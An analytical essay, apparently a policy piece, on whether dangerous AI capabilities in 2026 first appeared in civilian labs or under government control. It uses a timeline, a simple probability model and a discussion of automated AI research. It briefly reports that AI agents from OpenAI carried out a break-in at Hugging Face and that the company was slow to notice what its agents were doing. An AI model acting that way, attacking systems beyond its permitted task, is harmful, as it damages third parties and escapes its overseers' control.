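| 27 February | | Pentagon announces the designation of Anthropic |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | |
| 5 May | | CAISI signs testing agreements with three more companies |
| 2 and 5 June | | Executive order on early access; NSPM-11 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
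| 12 June | | Commerce Department restricts both models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | |
| August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | White House completes its secret testing framework |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | |
| 29 September | | White House accord with six companies |
| 4 October | | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |

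The June order came eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. R&D World reports that the new models "rattled Washington" and influenced both the order and the memorandum. The Cairo Review says Mythos was the main reason the United States and China considered a dialogue on governing frontier models at their May summit. The February designation came before Mythos, but it arose from a dispute over contract terms.

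In April OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, because of biosecurity concerns, but the June order covered only cyber capabilities.

### A simple timing model

The premise that dangerous capability appears first in civilian hands would fail if national-security authorities took control of the leading lab before it reached a given capability. A simple model can estimate how likely that is, counting the lab as securitized once it has become a de facto military site.

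Suppose that securitization arrives at a constant rate *s* and the capability at a constant rate *c*, and that neither affects the other. In any very short period, the chance of securitization is *s* times the length of the period, and the chance of the capability is *c* times that length. If one of them happens in that period, the chance that it is securitization is:

*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*)

Since the rates never change, this fraction is the same in every period. It is therefore also the overall chance that securitization comes first.

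A rate is easier to picture as a median wait, the time by which an event has an even chance of having happened. The median wait equals about 0.69 divided by the rate. If it is four years for securitization and two years for the capability, the rates are about 0.17 and 0.35 a year. The chance that securitization comes first is then 0.17 divided by the combined rate of 0.52, or one in three. This leaves a two in three chance that the lab reaches the capability as a civilian organisation.

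These waits are only illustrative, but which comes first depends heavily on how far away the capability is. If the median wait were ten years for the capability and still four for securitization, securitization would come first about 71 per cent of the time. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for capabilities that are close, even if governments never react to anything the labs build.

The model can also include a secret government programme that might reach the capability on its own. If the median wait for that programme is 20 years and the original waits stay at four and two years, the chance that a civilian lab reaches the capability first falls from about 67 to 62.5 per cent. An unlikely secret programme therefore makes much less difference than the control of existing labs.

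### Why the two rates are not independent

The events of 2026 contradict the assumption that capability and securitization are independent. Mythos Preview helped bring about the June measures, and The Cairo Review expects further jumps in capability to do the same. A model that takes everyone by surprise still appears in civilian hands, because any measures it prompts come afterward. Weaker models are the threat to the premise that dangerous capability appears first in civilian hands, because officials can take them as a warning and act before a more dangerous model appears.

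Suppose a lab first builds a model that frightens officials and later builds a fully dangerous one, with a median wait of one year for each step. If the median wait for securitization stays at four years throughout, securitization has a 20 per cent chance of coming before the first model and, if it doesn't, a 20 per cent chance of coming between the first and the second. Its overall chance of coming before the fully dangerous model is 36 per cent.

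If the warning cuts the median wait for securitization to one year, the lab still has an 80 per cent chance of completing the first step as a civilian organisation, but only a 50 per cent chance of completing the second. It therefore has a 40 per cent chance of completing both, which leaves a 60 per cent chance that securitization comes first. The only change is that officials react to the warning, since the capability is no further away than before.

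Other connections are harder to predict. A Chinese breakthrough might make American labs work faster and officials intervene sooner. If it doubled the rates of both lab progress and government intervention, the chance of securitization coming first would not change. Partial controls could slow a lab by excluding its foreign researchers, which would give officials more time to take over. They could also speed the lab up by giving it priority for chips and electricity.

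The rates are also unlikely to be constant. A war could greatly raise the chance of a takeover within weeks, while a change of president or Congress could lower it. Securitization may happen gradually, with no single date marking the change, and if the government controlled one lab, its rivals could still reach the capability first. The model can show which assumptions matter, but it cannot produce a reliable forecast.

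### Civilian in fact

The best argument that dangerous capability still appears first in civilian hands is that it did so in 2026. Companies trained and owned Mythos Preview, Astra and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They also discovered the capabilities, although OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing. The NSA appears in this record as a user of a commercial model, and the most important government measures came after the capabilities had appeared.

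The developers closest behind the leading labs were also civilian. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same gap. Even if every leading American lab came under military control, a civilian company abroad might still reach the next capability.

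The response to the Hugging Face break-in also looked largely civilian. OpenAI decided which training to pause, opened its records to independent investigators and published a technical report. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. A secret weapons programme would have faced little of this, and the public might never have learned about the break-in.

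The cyber capabilities of 2026 probably appeared first in civilian hands, at least in the sense that civilian labs trained, owned and first understood the models. A secret government program could have developed such capabilities earlier, but it would have needed an enormous supply of advanced chips and scarce researchers, and no public evidence suggests that any agency has assembled both.

### Civilian in name

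A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that ownership no longer matters much. An intelligence agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement. Two months later, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping that agency, and the Commerce Department had forced the company to withdraw the model's successors.

A new process could also let the White House approve which partners get early access to models through programmes such as Project Glasswing, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article relaying CNBC. A White House official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. The process could be voluntary and still give the White House a say over partners if companies expect trouble for refusing.

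Cloud companies may also share control with labs and the government. After Amazon's part in the Fable 5 case, The Cairo Review suggests that these companies could become something like regulators, because they host the models and can see some of what happens to them. Such a company is civilian, but it may also be a large military supplier.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the civilian testing body had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is weaker support for the sceptic, because the White House is itself civilian.

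The sceptic is right about first use and partly right about release, but wrong about training, where there is no public sign that officials directed any of the models involved. The sceptic also overlooks how much the companies still decided after June. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating, held back parts of its development, restarted a large training run on 28 August and set the initial limits on access. A company that was civilian only in name would have had much less freedom to do this, unless officials had secretly approved each decision.

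### Automated AI research

The premise that dangerous capability appears first in civilian hands is most likely to fail for a later capability. The leading candidate is a model's ability to do most AI research by itself, because this could speed up work on every other capability. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic published an essay in early June arguing that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for strengthening its safeguards.

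By the time a lab builds an automated researcher, officials may be much better placed to take control than they were before Mythos. They have already tested an export order, set up security partnerships and begun planning secure computing facilities. The lab would also have a reason to ask for protection, since a thief could use the stolen model to build better ones.

If a model could do most of the researchers' work, the risk that they would leave, one of the main obstacles to a government takeover, would also matter less. The government would still need people who could judge whether the model's research was sound, but perhaps only dozens, whereas a lab now needs thousands of staff.

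There are still good reasons to expect automated research to appear first at a company. It will probably develop gradually, as models take over one task after another, and there may be no single result that alarms officials as Mythos did. A lab can use such a model internally for months without announcing it. Even if the lab shows officials the model, they may have trouble recognising what it can do, because the best evidence would be faster work inside the lab.

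Whether a lab is still civilian when it automates most of its research therefore depends heavily on how soon that happens. If it happened within a year or two, probably no government would be ready to run the work, though officials might learn of it early. If it took five years or more, with several frightening models along the way, the state would be much more likely to have taken control first.
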